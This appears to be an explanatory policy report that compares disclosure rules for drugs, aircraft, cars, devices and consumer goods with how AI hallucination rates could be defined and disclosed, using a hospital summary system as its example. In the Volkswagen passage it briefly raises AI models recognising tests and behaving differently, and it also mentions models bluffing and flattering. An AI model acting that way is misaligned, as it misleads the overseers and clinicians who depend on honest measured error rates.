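American labels normally give percentages for how often adverse reactions occur. European labels sort reactions into standard frequency classes, which the European Commission defines in its guideline on product information. The last column of the table shows what each class would mean for the hospital's 1,000 summaries a day.

| Class | Share of patients affected | Equivalent for the summary system |
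|---|---|---|
| Very common | At least 1 in 10 | 100 or more faulty summaries a day |
| Common | At least 1 in 100, but under 1 in 10 | 10 to 99 a day |
| Uncommon | At least 1 in 1,000, but under 1 in 100 | 1 to 9 a day |
| Rare | At least 1 in 10,000, but under 1 in 1,000 | Less than one a day, but at least one every ten days |
| Very rare | Under 1 in 10,000 | Less than one every ten days |

The classes give "rare" a fixed meaning, which most AI brochures do not. Pieces Technologies' advertised rate of severe hallucinations, below 1 in 100,000, would count as "very rare". But each middle class spans a factor of ten. Systems that failed in 2% and 9% of summaries would both be called "common", so a hospital choosing between them would want the actual rates.

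The guideline has a sixth class, "not known", for reactions whose frequency nobody can estimate. Companies are not allowed to base a frequency class on the number of reports doctors send in, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported. The British label therefore lists the frequency of liver injury from fezolinetant as "not known". A disclosure rule for AI should also allow "not known". Otherwise, developers will be tempted to invent a rate for failures they have seen only in complaints.

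Fezolinetant's American label also carries a caution about side-effect rates that the FDA recommends for drug labels generally. Companies run trials under widely varying conditions, so readers cannot directly compare the rates from one drug's trials with those from another's, and the rates in practice may be different.

The drug's first two trials, which followed the same protocol, show how much this can matter. By week 12, women on placebo had 3.9 fewer hot flushes a day in the first trial and 5.0 fewer in the second, while women on the approved dose had 6.4 and 7.5 fewer. The drug's advantage over placebo was therefore almost identical in both trials, at about two and a half hot flushes a day. But if Astellas had run only the second trial, and a rival had tested an equally good drug only in the first, a doctor comparing the two labels would have thought fezolinetant better by about one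 hot flush a day.

AI developers test on different records, use different scoring rules and often have no comparison group, so their published rates are probably even less comparable. Drug law deals with this problem partly by restricting claims. The labelling rule generally requires adequate and well-controlled studies before a drug's label can claim fewer or milder side effects than a competitor's.

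### Unpublished trials and the 2007 law

A label reflects the trials that the FDA saw, but doctors also read medical journals, where companies long had more control over what appeared. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) measured the difference between the FDA's records and the journals. Companies must register trials with the FDA in advance if they will use them to seek approval, so the agency has records of unsuccessful trials as well as successful ones. According to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, the study covered 74 trials of 12 drugs, with 12,564 patients. For each trial, the researchers noted the FDA's verdict and looked for a matching journal article.

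Of 74 antidepressant trials, the FDA considered 38 positive, and 37 of those were published. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, 22 of those were never published, 11 were published in a form that conveyed a positive result, and only three were published in a form that readers could recognise as disappointing. In the journals, 94% of trials appeared successful, compared with 51% in the FDA's assessment, and the average effect was 32% larger than in the FDA's data. The unpublished share varied by drug, and *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* puts it at zero for fluoxetine and 67% for bupropion.

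Some of the distortion happened inside published papers. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* extended the set to 105 trials by adding newer antidepressants, and found ten negative trials that appeared positive in print because their reports left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome for a secondary one. The advance protocol matters to readers as well as regulators because without it they can't tell that an outcome was switched.

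Congress had already passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 when Turner's study came out. The Act covers most trials of drugs and medical devices after the earliest phase. The organisation responsible must register the trial on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. It must generally post results, including tables of serious adverse events, within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome, but it can delay if the product isn't yet approved. All three fezolinetant trials have public registration numbers.

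Compliance has been mediocre. In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) identified 4,209 trials in the register's September 2019 data whose results were due. Only 41% had reported within the one-year limit, and 64% had reported at all. Companies complied considerably more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the FDA had not yet imposed one.

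Publication seems to have improved. If the 105-trial study classified the original 74 as Turner did, then 11 of the 16 newer negative trials were published, compared with 14 of the 36 older ones. These numbers are small, and apart from the change in the law, the scandal itself made journals and companies more careful.

AI developers have no equivalent of either register. The developer of the summary system could test it on ten sets of records, disclose the set with a 2% failure rate and omit the one with 6%, all without stating anything false. A disclosure rule would still allow this if it specified the metric and the sample size but didn't make developers declare their tests beforehand, and the antidepressant record suggests that some developers would do it.

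### Reporting after approval

Astellas tested the approved dose on 1,100 women. A reaction that affects one user in 10,000 would have about a 90% chance of not appearing in a group that size. By May 2024, American pharmacies were supplying the drug to about 28,700 patients a month (FDA, 2024), and roughly three of them would be expected to have such a reaction. Trials also tend to exclude the frailest patients and watch the rest closely, so ordinary use involves people and habits that were not part of the trials.

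Under eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, a drug company has 15 days to tell the FDA about an adverse event that is both serious and unexpected. It must report other adverse events every quarter for three years and then annually. The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if the company fails to keep records or report.

An event is "unexpected" if it isn't on the label, or if it is more severe or more specific than what the label describes. In the rule's example, the death of liver tissue is still unexpected if the label mentions only raised liver enzymes. Without this definition, a company could list "liver problems" and treat every later liver failure as expected. Without a similar definition for AI, a developer could disclose only that "outputs may contain inaccuracies" and treat every later failure as expected.

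Fezolinetant's first label (Astellas, 2023) warned of raised liver enzymes but had no boxed warning. The FDA then received a report of a patient who developed jaundice, dark urine and itching within 40 days of starting the drug. Her liver tests had been normal beforehand, her doctor ruled out other causes, and she recovered after stopping. The FDA concluded that the drug was responsible. In September 2024 it added a warning about liver injury and called for more frequent blood tests, and in December it added a boxed warning about the risk.

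One report was enough partly because the trials had already found enzyme elevations and possible liver injuries, so the FDA could compare it with those findings. The labelling rule also requires a new warning once there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association", even without definitive proof.

But the system relies on doctors and patients to notice side effects and report them voluntarily. Some side effects, such as jaundice, are hard to miss. When an AI system omits an allergy from a patient's summary, the error causes no symptoms until someone prescribes the wrong drug, and even then staff may blame the prescriber. Voluntary reports would probably catch a smaller share of an AI system's failures than of a drug's side effects.

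### How far the comparison with AI holds

Because a drug's composition stays the same, the fezolinetant trial results still apply to the 45-milligram tablet that a woman takes today. But the summary system's developer may replace the underlying language model twice in a year, and even a small change, like the extra processing step that Asgari and colleagues tried, can multiply the serious errors.

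A disclosure rule would apply to the finished summary product, whose purpose is about as narrow as a drug's, even though the language model behind it may also draft legal letters. Drugs can have varied uses too, because doctors may prescribe them outside the label, even when they have only one indication, as fezolinetant does.

The gap in legal power is harder to close. Astellas accepted the FDA's wording because the agency decides whether the company can sell the drug. A regulator that could only demand disclosure would have much less leverage over a developer that wanted vaguer wording.

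A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening shows that at least some AI systems can be tested the way drugs are, although some people conclude that AI changes too fast and does too many things for such testing. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms scoring up to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

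The trial had most of the features of a good drug trial. The researchers registered it publicly and set out three analyses in the protocol. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first covered 80,033 women and checked that radiologists using AI were not finding fewer cancers. The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include those that screening missed. They occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that AI support was not meaningfully worse. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without, and the rate of false alarms was the same in both groups.

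Version changes remain a problem even here. The trial began in 2021 and reported its final results almost five years later. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the software as Transpara 1.7.0. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7.0, but did no better on interval cancers. The update looks like an improvement, but the trial can't show how radiologists would use it.

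A health system can afford such trials. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that Britain's National Health Service has begun recruiting for a still larger screening trial, EDITH. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) puts the budget at £10 million for nearly 700,000 women, or about £14 each. A small software company could not pay £10 million for every release.

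Mammography software is unusually easy to evaluate because it produces a single score and a missed cancer usually becomes apparent in time. Nothing comparable exposes an invented diagnosis. But a trial of the summary system wouldn't have to wait two years for results. Researchers could randomly assign patients to AI-drafted or clinician-written summaries, then have readers check both kinds against the records without knowing which were which. When the developer changed the model, it could also run the new version on the same records and compare the errors directly, which a drug company can't do with a new drug and past patients.

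## How do product-safety rules handle known ways a product can fail?

Product-safety rules usually require a manufacturer to reduce a known danger as well as disclose it. They also tend to be more specific than AI laws. For example, they define severity classes for aircraft failures and set the speed at which a car must be driven during a fuel test. They have worked badly when a company could rate its own failures using untested assumptions, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX, or when a product could detect that it was being tested, as Volkswagen's software did.

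| Product | What the company must state | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Significant risks that remain after design changes | Users | With the device |
| Airliners | How systems can fail, how severe each failure is and how improbable | The aviation regulator, and pilots through their manuals | Before approval, and again after new discoveries |
| Cars | Fuel economy on a standard test; crashes involving automated driving | Buyers; the road-safety regulator | At sale; within five days for serious crashes |
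| Consumer goods | Warnings about foreseeable dangers; defects that could seriously injure someone | Users; the consumer-safety regulator | At sale; within 24 hours of learning of the hazard |

### Remaining risks in medical devices

EU law requires makers of medical devices to first reduce risks through design as far as possible, then add protections such as alarms, and finally use warnings and training for the risks that remain. The instructions for use must list these remaining risks, which the law calls residual risks.

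If the hospital's summary system counted as a device, its developer would have to do more than warn that allergies may be missing. The developer might have to make the system copy allergies directly from the record's allergy list, so that the language model couldn't omit them, and require clinicians to confirm that part of the draft before signing. The instructions would then warn about omissions that could still occur.

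Medical device manufacturers normally follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks. For each hazard, the manufacturer estimates how likely harm is and how severe it would be, and compares the result with limits it set beforehand. It reduces the risks that exceed those limits, checks that its fixes haven't created new ones, and keeps collecting evidence after the device is sold.

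The standard also explains how to split the probability of harm into the chance that a hazardous situation arises and the chance that it then injures someone. Suppose 1% of 1,000 daily summaries omit an allergy and clinicians miss three in ten of those omissions. Three summaries a day would then enter the record with an allergy missing. If one in 1,000 of those patients later receives a drug they are allergic to and reacts badly, the system injures about one patient a year. The developer can measure the 1%, but the other two figures depend on the hospital.

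ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to tell users about significant residual risks, but not to give a rate. The hospital might therefore read that "allergies may be missing" while the 1% figure stayed in the developer's files. IEC 62304, the companion standard for device software, does not rely on such rates because engineers have no agreed way to estimate the probability that software will fail. Manufacturers must instead assign a safety class on the assumption that it will.

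In January 2025 the FDA tried to be more specific about AI by publishing draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the draft encourages manufacturers to write clear labels explaining what the AI does, its limitations and how to use it. It also recommends that labels report test results and describe the data behind them. Manufacturers don't have to follow FDA guidance, but most would hesitate to ignore it because the FDA decides whether they can sell their devices.

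The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed its completion as a second-tier priority. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has moved it to the top tier for the year ending September 2027 and also plans draft guidance on generative AI.

In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative-AI devices. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper rates a device on how independently it acts and how much harm would result from relying on a wrong output. The summary system would score high for harm, because omitting an allergy can kill a patient. It nominally has little independence, since a clinician approves every draft, but when a clinician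 signs without reading, the system has in effect written the record by itself. A regulator would need to score the device on how hospitals actually use it, which the developer may not know before sale. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments on the paper, with widely varying advice, so the FDA's decision is hard to predict.

### Aircraft failures ranked by severity

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs in the United States, limits how often a failure may happen based on how severe it is. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one accepted way for manufacturers to meet this rule. The last column of the table applies the same limits to the hospital's 1,000 summaries a day, treating each summary as one flight hour.

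| Class | Typical effect | Maximum probability per flight hour | Equivalent for the summary system |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | One a day |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | One every 100 days |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | One every 27 years |
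| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | One every 2,700 years |

The limit of one in a billion comes from old accident records. These suggested that there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and that failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents. Regulators didn't want new designs to do worse, so they allowed one serious accident from system failures per 10 million flight hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them.

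The numbers don't transfer to the hospital. A summary that omits a penicillin allergy could kill one patient, which is closest to "hazardous", but doctors surely omit allergies more than once every 27 years. The classes are more useful, because a disclosure rule could define three or four levels of harm and require developers to report a separate failure rate for each, so that they couldn't hide serious errors among trivial ones.

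The FAA requires catastrophes to have a low probability, and it also requires that no single failure can cause one, however unlikely the manufacturer believes that failure to be.

The FAA also limits when a manufacturer can count on pilots to correct a failure. The manufacturer must verify that the aircraft alerts the pilots, that they will recognise the alert, and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. If they can't, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system. The FAA uses these checks instead of calculating the probability that a crew will make a mistake, which it doesn't consider feasible.

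The summary system would not pass, because nothing alerts the clinician to an omitted allergy. The FAA calls such hidden failures "latent" and considers routine crew checks an undesirable way to find them if a reliable automatic alert is practical. By that standard, having a clinician review every draft is a weak safeguard. A developer that relies on it should at least have to disclose how many errors reviewers caught in its tests.

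### What Boeing left out about the 737 MAX

Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS to the 737 MAX so that the plane would handle like earlier 737s. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS pushed the nose down without a command from the pilots. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of the planes crashed after false readings from a single sensor on each plane repeatedly triggered MCAS. The crashes killed 346 people.

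Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the aircraft's movement but not the faulty sensor, which also set off several other alarms in both accidents. Congressional investigators found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulation and considered the result catastrophic.

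Boeing also expanded MCAS during development. It was originally meant for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but the final version also worked at low speed and could move the horizontal tail about four times as far. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about this change. The group had agreed to leave MCAS out of its training report, and the pilots' manuals didn't explain it either. (A jury later acquitted the one employee whom prosecutors charged.)

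Disclosure to a regulator evidently doesn't protect people if the regulator waits to act. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA had some of the necessary information. In December 2018, it estimated that the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and a second one crashed three months later.

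Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. A company seeking approval for an airliner must now tell the FAA about any system that acts on the flight controls without a pilot's command, including how it works and how it can fail. The company must also identify failures it expects to be hazardous or catastrophic, and report new discoveries or design changes that would materially alter its earlier submissions. Flight manuals must describe these systems and what crews should do when the systems fail. The FAA says its 2024 circular carries out an instruction in the Act to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times.

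The duty to report design changes would suit AI particularly well. Suppose the summary system originally only condensed clinicians' notes, and then an update made it rewrite the list of current medicines too. The failure rate measured before the update would be nearly worthless for the new version. Under a rule like the 2020 Act, the developer would have to disclose the new function and how it can fail, and the clinicians who check the drafts would also have to be told.

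### Standard fuel tests and Volkswagen's software

Fuel-economy labels let buyers compare rival products on the same test, which none of the AI laws has achieved. In the United States, cars drive a simulated trip on rollers in a laboratory, at speeds the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) prescribes for each second. A driver may never achieve the mileage on the label, but a car that does better on the test will usually use less fuel on the road too.

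The EPA's original fuel-economy tests were too gentle, with no air conditioning and no speeds above 60 miles an hour. From the 1985 model year, the EPA reduced city results by 10% and highway results by 22% before they went on the label. For 2008 models, it added tests at higher speeds, in cold weather and with the air conditioning on, which lowered city figures by about 12% on average and highway figures by about 8%.

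Europe took longer to act and had a bigger problem. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that in 2001 new cars emitted about 8% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the official test, and that by the mid-2010s they emitted about 40% more. Car makers had become better at exploiting the test's tolerances. The EU introduced a more realistic test in 2017 and now requires new cars to record the fuel they actually use. The first results, for cars registered in 2021, showed a gap of about 20%. Plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times their official figure, largely because owners charged them less often than was assumed in the test.

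A regulator could give every developer of summary software the same patient records and scoring rules, then compare the results with errors found in hospitals. Those results would still depend on assumptions about how people use the software. Official fuel-consumption figures for plug-in hybrids were too low partly because they assumed drivers would charge their cars more often than they did. A failure rate that assumes clinicians read every draft carefully could likewise be wrong if they don't.

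Volkswagen cheated on pollution tests by installing software in its diesel cars that used signals such as steering, speed and air pressure to recognise a laboratory test. The cars ran their pollution controls fully only when the software detected a test, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

US law already required Volkswagen to disclose its software for detecting emissions tests when it applied for approval, but the company left it out. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap between test and road emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Volkswagen offered technical excuses for more than a year, and admitted the truth only after regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 models. The EU has since added road tests to its approval process. AI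 developers may face a similar problem, although a model can recognise a test without anyone having programmed it to. Unannounced checks during ordinary use seem equally sensible for AI.

### Crash reports for automated driving

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve cars before sale, so it depends heavily on reports about cars already in use. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires the companies it names to report crashes involving automated driving systems or the simpler driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision. They have five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, they also have five days to report a crash that requires a tow truck,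 and they must report some less serious crashes monthly.

The order closes loopholes that an AI rule would also face. A company has "notice" of a crash as soon as it receives an allegation from any source, including a news report, even if it hasn't verified the facts. The driving system counts as engaged if it was operating at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company can't exclude a crash because the system returned control to the driver at the last moment. An AI rule could likewise count an injury as AI-related even if a clinician had edited one line of a faulty AI-generated summary before signing it.

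Most of the crash report is public, but companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether it was operating within its intended conditions, and the narrative of the crash. Outsiders would probably want these items most. Similarly, a hospital that read about a patient's death caused by an AI-generated summary would need to know whether it was using the same version of the AI.

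NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) records that the agency applied to the White House budget office in 2026 to keep collecting the crash reports. Its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the older reporting system wasn't enough because reports arrived quarterly, covered deaths only when someone had alleged a defect, and didn't identify vehicles with automation. The agency also defends its 2025 decision to give companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, because its staff often didn't follow up for several days anyway and companies had complained about having to keep people available on weekends and holidays. It expects the amended order to take companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319.

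That seems a fair trade, but another change is harder to defend. In *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program*, Consumer Reports objects that companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash if the only qualifying result is that the car needed towing. Ordinary people can already buy these systems, so the change removes evidence about the most widely used technology.

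Like other incident reports, these reports don't give a failure rate, because the order doesn't require companies to report miles driven. Car makers also differ in how much data their vehicles send back, so a company that monitors its cars closely may look worse than one that hears about crashes only from customers. An AI incident rule should require developers to report how often their systems are used, as well as the failures.

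The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would require makers of automated vehicles to prepare a safety case and make it available to regulators. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe. A safety case can connect a failure rate to the safeguards against that failure, but the company writing it has an interest in concluding that its system is safe.

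### Warnings and hazard reports for consumer goods

American courts address many of the known dangers of ordinary products through the duty to warn. A manufacturer can be liable if someone is injured because it failed to give a reasonable warning about a danger it knew of or should have foreseen. A jury decides afterwards, without a prescribed metric, whether the warning was good enough. This leaves room for common sense but gives a developer little guidance beforehand.

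A warning doesn't normally excuse a design that the manufacturer could reasonably have made safer. If an AI tool could easily have copied allergies from the list in a patient's record, a sentence in the manual saying it may omit them might not protect the developer in court. The proposed RISE Act would weaken this principle for AI by offering immunity to developers that disclose.

Many states also recognise a duty to warn after sale if the manufacturer learns of a substantial risk and can identify and reach the people using the product. A company that sold toasters through shops ten years ago would struggle to find its customers, but the developer of the summary system knows every hospital that uses it and could put a warning on the screen within hours.

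American courts haven't settled when software counts as a product, so it is less certain that these rules apply to it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, due to cover products sold from 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. It also lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court may presume that its product was defective. A developer with no record of its tests could find it harder to defend its product.

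The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) says that a manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer must report to it within 24 hours of obtaining information about a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury, even if nobody has been hurt or filed a lawsuit. A company that is unsure whether it must report may investigate, normally for no more than ten working days. After that, the agency presumes that the company knows whatever a diligent investigation would have found.

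Two recent penalties suggest that companies can fall short by changing a product without immediately reporting its defect. CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026) concerns treadmills that could speed up or stop without warning. Between March 2018 and October 2022, the company received at least 874 reports of this, 71 of which involved injuries. It changed production twice in 2021 to reduce the danger but did not immediately report the problem, according to the agency. CPSC's *Shimano Agrees to Pay $11.5 Million Civil Penalty* (2026) concerns bicycle cranksets that could break apart. Shimano received thousands of warranty claims about them and made nine rounds of manufacturing and design changes without immediately reporting the defect.

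In both cases, the repairs were good evidence that the company knew of the problem. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that quietly rewrites its model's instructions to stop it from leaving out allergies. But developers adjust AI systems constantly, and if they had to report every adjustment, regulators would soon stop reading the reports. A rule could require immediate reports only for failures in the highest severity classes and let developers list the rest in a periodic update.

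The reports have limited value to other buyers because the CPSC generally has to keep them confidential until it reaches a settlement, files a complaint, makes a public safety finding or gets the company's consent. That delay may be tolerable for a treadmill, which the company can recall, but a hospital using the summary system every day needs the warning when the regulator gets it.

Enforcement is also limited. Arnold & Porter's *Shimano, Inc. and Shimano North America Holding, Inc. Agree to Settle* (2026) counts only two CPSC penalty settlements in fiscal year 2025, although the agency reached two more in less than half of fiscal year 2026. Arnold & Porter's *CPSC Notification Requirements* (2026) explains that the commissioners delegated almost all their authority to the chairman to cope with the loss of a quorum, and as of April no court had ruled on whether this was legal. Companies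 may be less likely to meet a 24-hour deadline if they doubt that anyone will enforce it.

### Why hardware failure rates are easier to predict

An aircraft manufacturer can't test for a failure that occurs once in a billion flight hours, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Instead, it calculates how often such a failure will occur from the failure rates of individual parts. Engineers know these rates reasonably well because similar parts have flown for millions of hours and because metal fatigue and wear follow known physics. If each of two sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

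The FAA acknowledges that data on parts are usually too imprecise to estimate failure probabilities accurately, and for the more serious classes of failure it accepts calculated probabilities up to two or three times the nominal limit. It also warns manufacturers to look for common causes, such as a fire or a design error that disables two sensors at once.

Nobody can calculate an AI system's failure rate in this way. A language model has no parts with long service records, and it doesn't wear out. It fails when it receives an input it handles badly, so its failure rate depends on how often such inputs arise, which differs between hospitals. Adding a second model as a checker may help less than expected. If the checker missed one error in ten at random, the 20 faulty summaries a day would fall to two. But if both models misread the same ambiguous notes, most of the 20 would remain.

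Aviation has the same difficulty with conventional software, and its main software standard, DO-178C, doesn't include a method for calculating failure rates. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts "development assurance" instead. The manufacturer documents the system's requirements, checks that they are complete and correct, and verifies that the design meets them, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. This is harder for a language model, because its developer can't write down a complete set of requirements for a good summary or trace each one to a piece of code.

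AI developers have an advantage because many of their systems' failures are common enough to count. A developer can run the summary system on thousands of past records without endangering anyone and observe a 2% failure rate directly. For a deadly error too rare to appear in such a test, a disclosure rule could require the developer to describe its safeguards and list the rate as "not known", a term used on European drug labels.

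## What is a hallucination rate, and which version should a rule require?

A hallucination rate is the number of hallucinations evaluators count in a test, divided by the number of chances the system had to produce one. Evaluators disagree about how to count both. One OpenAI model's rate on a single set of answers is 26%, 33% or 54%, depending on the denominator. For the hospital's summary system, a rule should probably require disclosure of the share of summaries containing at least one serious statement that the patient's record doesn't support. For systems that answer questions, it should require the numbers of right, partly right and wrong answers, and of questions the system declined to answer. Readers can calculate any of the usual rates from these.

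### False statements and unsupported statements

The word "hallucination" covers both factuality errors, which are false statements about the world, and faithfulness errors, which are statements the source document doesn't support, even if they are true. A summary that accurately repeats a false claim from its source contains a factuality error but not a faithfulness error.

| The draft lists | Does the record support it? | Is it true? | Type of error |
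|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, which the record mentions and the patient has | Yes | Yes | None |
| A penicillin allergy that is in the record, but that another hospital has since ruled out | Yes | No | Factuality |
| Asthma, which the patient has but the record never mentions | No | Yes | Faithfulness |
| Epilepsy, which the patient doesn't have and the record never mentions | No | No | Both |

Faithfulness is the better measure for the summary system. An evaluator can check it using only the record, while checking every statement for truth would mean examining the patients. It also seems unfair to blame the developer for an outdated allergy that the system copied correctly. The asthma should still count as an error, because the system was right only by chance, and a clinician who tries to trace the diagnosis will find nothing in the record.

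A chatbot that answers a lawyer's question from memory has no source document, so only factuality applies. A tool that searches a database of judgments before answering needs both measures, because it can invent a judgment or faithfully report one that a higher court has since overturned.

Some researchers, such as Li, Yi and Chen (2025) in *Beyond Accuracy*, also count flattery, oversimplification and a false impression that experts agree as hallucinations. All of these can mislead people, but evaluators would often disagree about whether a sentence was oversimplified, so they are an unreliable basis for a number that developers must disclose by law.

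### Rates per claim and per summary

Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences, in notes that averaged 29 sentences. If the errors were scattered at random, about 35% of the notes would contain at least one, but if they were bunched in a few notes, the share would be much lower. So a hospital can't work out from the sentence rate how many of its patients would get a faulty note, which is probably what it most wants to know.

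Many evaluators divide the text into claims instead of sentences, because one sentence can contain several claims. "Asthma, treated with salbutamol since 2019" contains a diagnosis, a drug and a date. Another evaluator might treat it as one claim and get a different rate from the same text. A developer can also lower a rate per claim by adding material that is almost impossible to get wrong. If 1,000 summaries contain 20,000 claims and 60 are unsupported, the rate is 0.3%. Adding ten safe claims to each summary, such as the patient's name and date of birth, would reduce the rate to 0.2% without removing any errors.

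A rate per summary is harder to dilute, but it makes long summaries look worse because they have more chances for a mistake. A developer could lower the rate by having the system write shorter summaries that leave more out. The rule should therefore also require developers to report the average summary length and a separate rate for omissions.

Evaluators who work together also need a way to combine their opinions. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) used two collections of news summaries that experts had already checked against the original articles. In one, a summary counted as free of hallucinations only if all three experts gave it full marks for consistency. In the other, the experts voted on each sentence, and a summary failed if a majority rejected any sentence. If only one of three reviewers objected to a line in a patient's summary,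 the summary would fail under the first rule and pass under the second. A developer that could choose the voting rule after seeing the marks could easily improve its rate.

### Wrong answers, attempts and abstentions

Question-answering systems raise a further problem because they can decline to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Newer models have replaced both, but their results still show how much a hallucination rate depends on the denominator. The last three rows of the table follow from the first three.

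| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempted answers | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all responses that weren't right | 33% | 99% |

For every 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini attempted 48 and got 26 wrong, or 54% of its attempts. It abstained on the other 52, so it failed to answer 78 correctly, and the 26 wrong answers were 33% of those.

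False answers as a share of all questions measure how often a user will receive one. As a share of attempted answers, they measure how far to trust an answer the system has given, which is what a clinician needs to know before acting on it. As a share of responses that weren't right, they measure how often the system gives a false answer instead of declining when it fails to give the right one. All three are reasonable, and a company could call any of them its hallucination rate. The maker of gpt-5-thinking-mini would presumably advertise the share of all questions, which is 26%, while a competitor would cite the share of attempted answers, which is more than half.

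Accuracy alone would favour o4-mini over gpt-5-thinking-mini, by 24% to 22%, although o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers. But gpt-5-thinking-mini left 52 of every 100 questions unanswered, so its users would have to look up those answers elsewhere.

### How a very small model can have a low hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes the bluffing rate for most major models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the test behind it. It originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no search tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. Another model then marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers in these four groups, the three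 main measures are:

- Accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The index, now also called the net score, runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. On the SimpleQA results above, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 and o4-mini −51.

A partially correct answer is accurate but not precise enough, such as "25" when the right figure is 24.8, and it doesn't count as a hallucination. That seems fair for Jackson and colleagues' example, a question about the energy content of coal, but a rule for medical software might need to treat a rounded drug dose as wrong.

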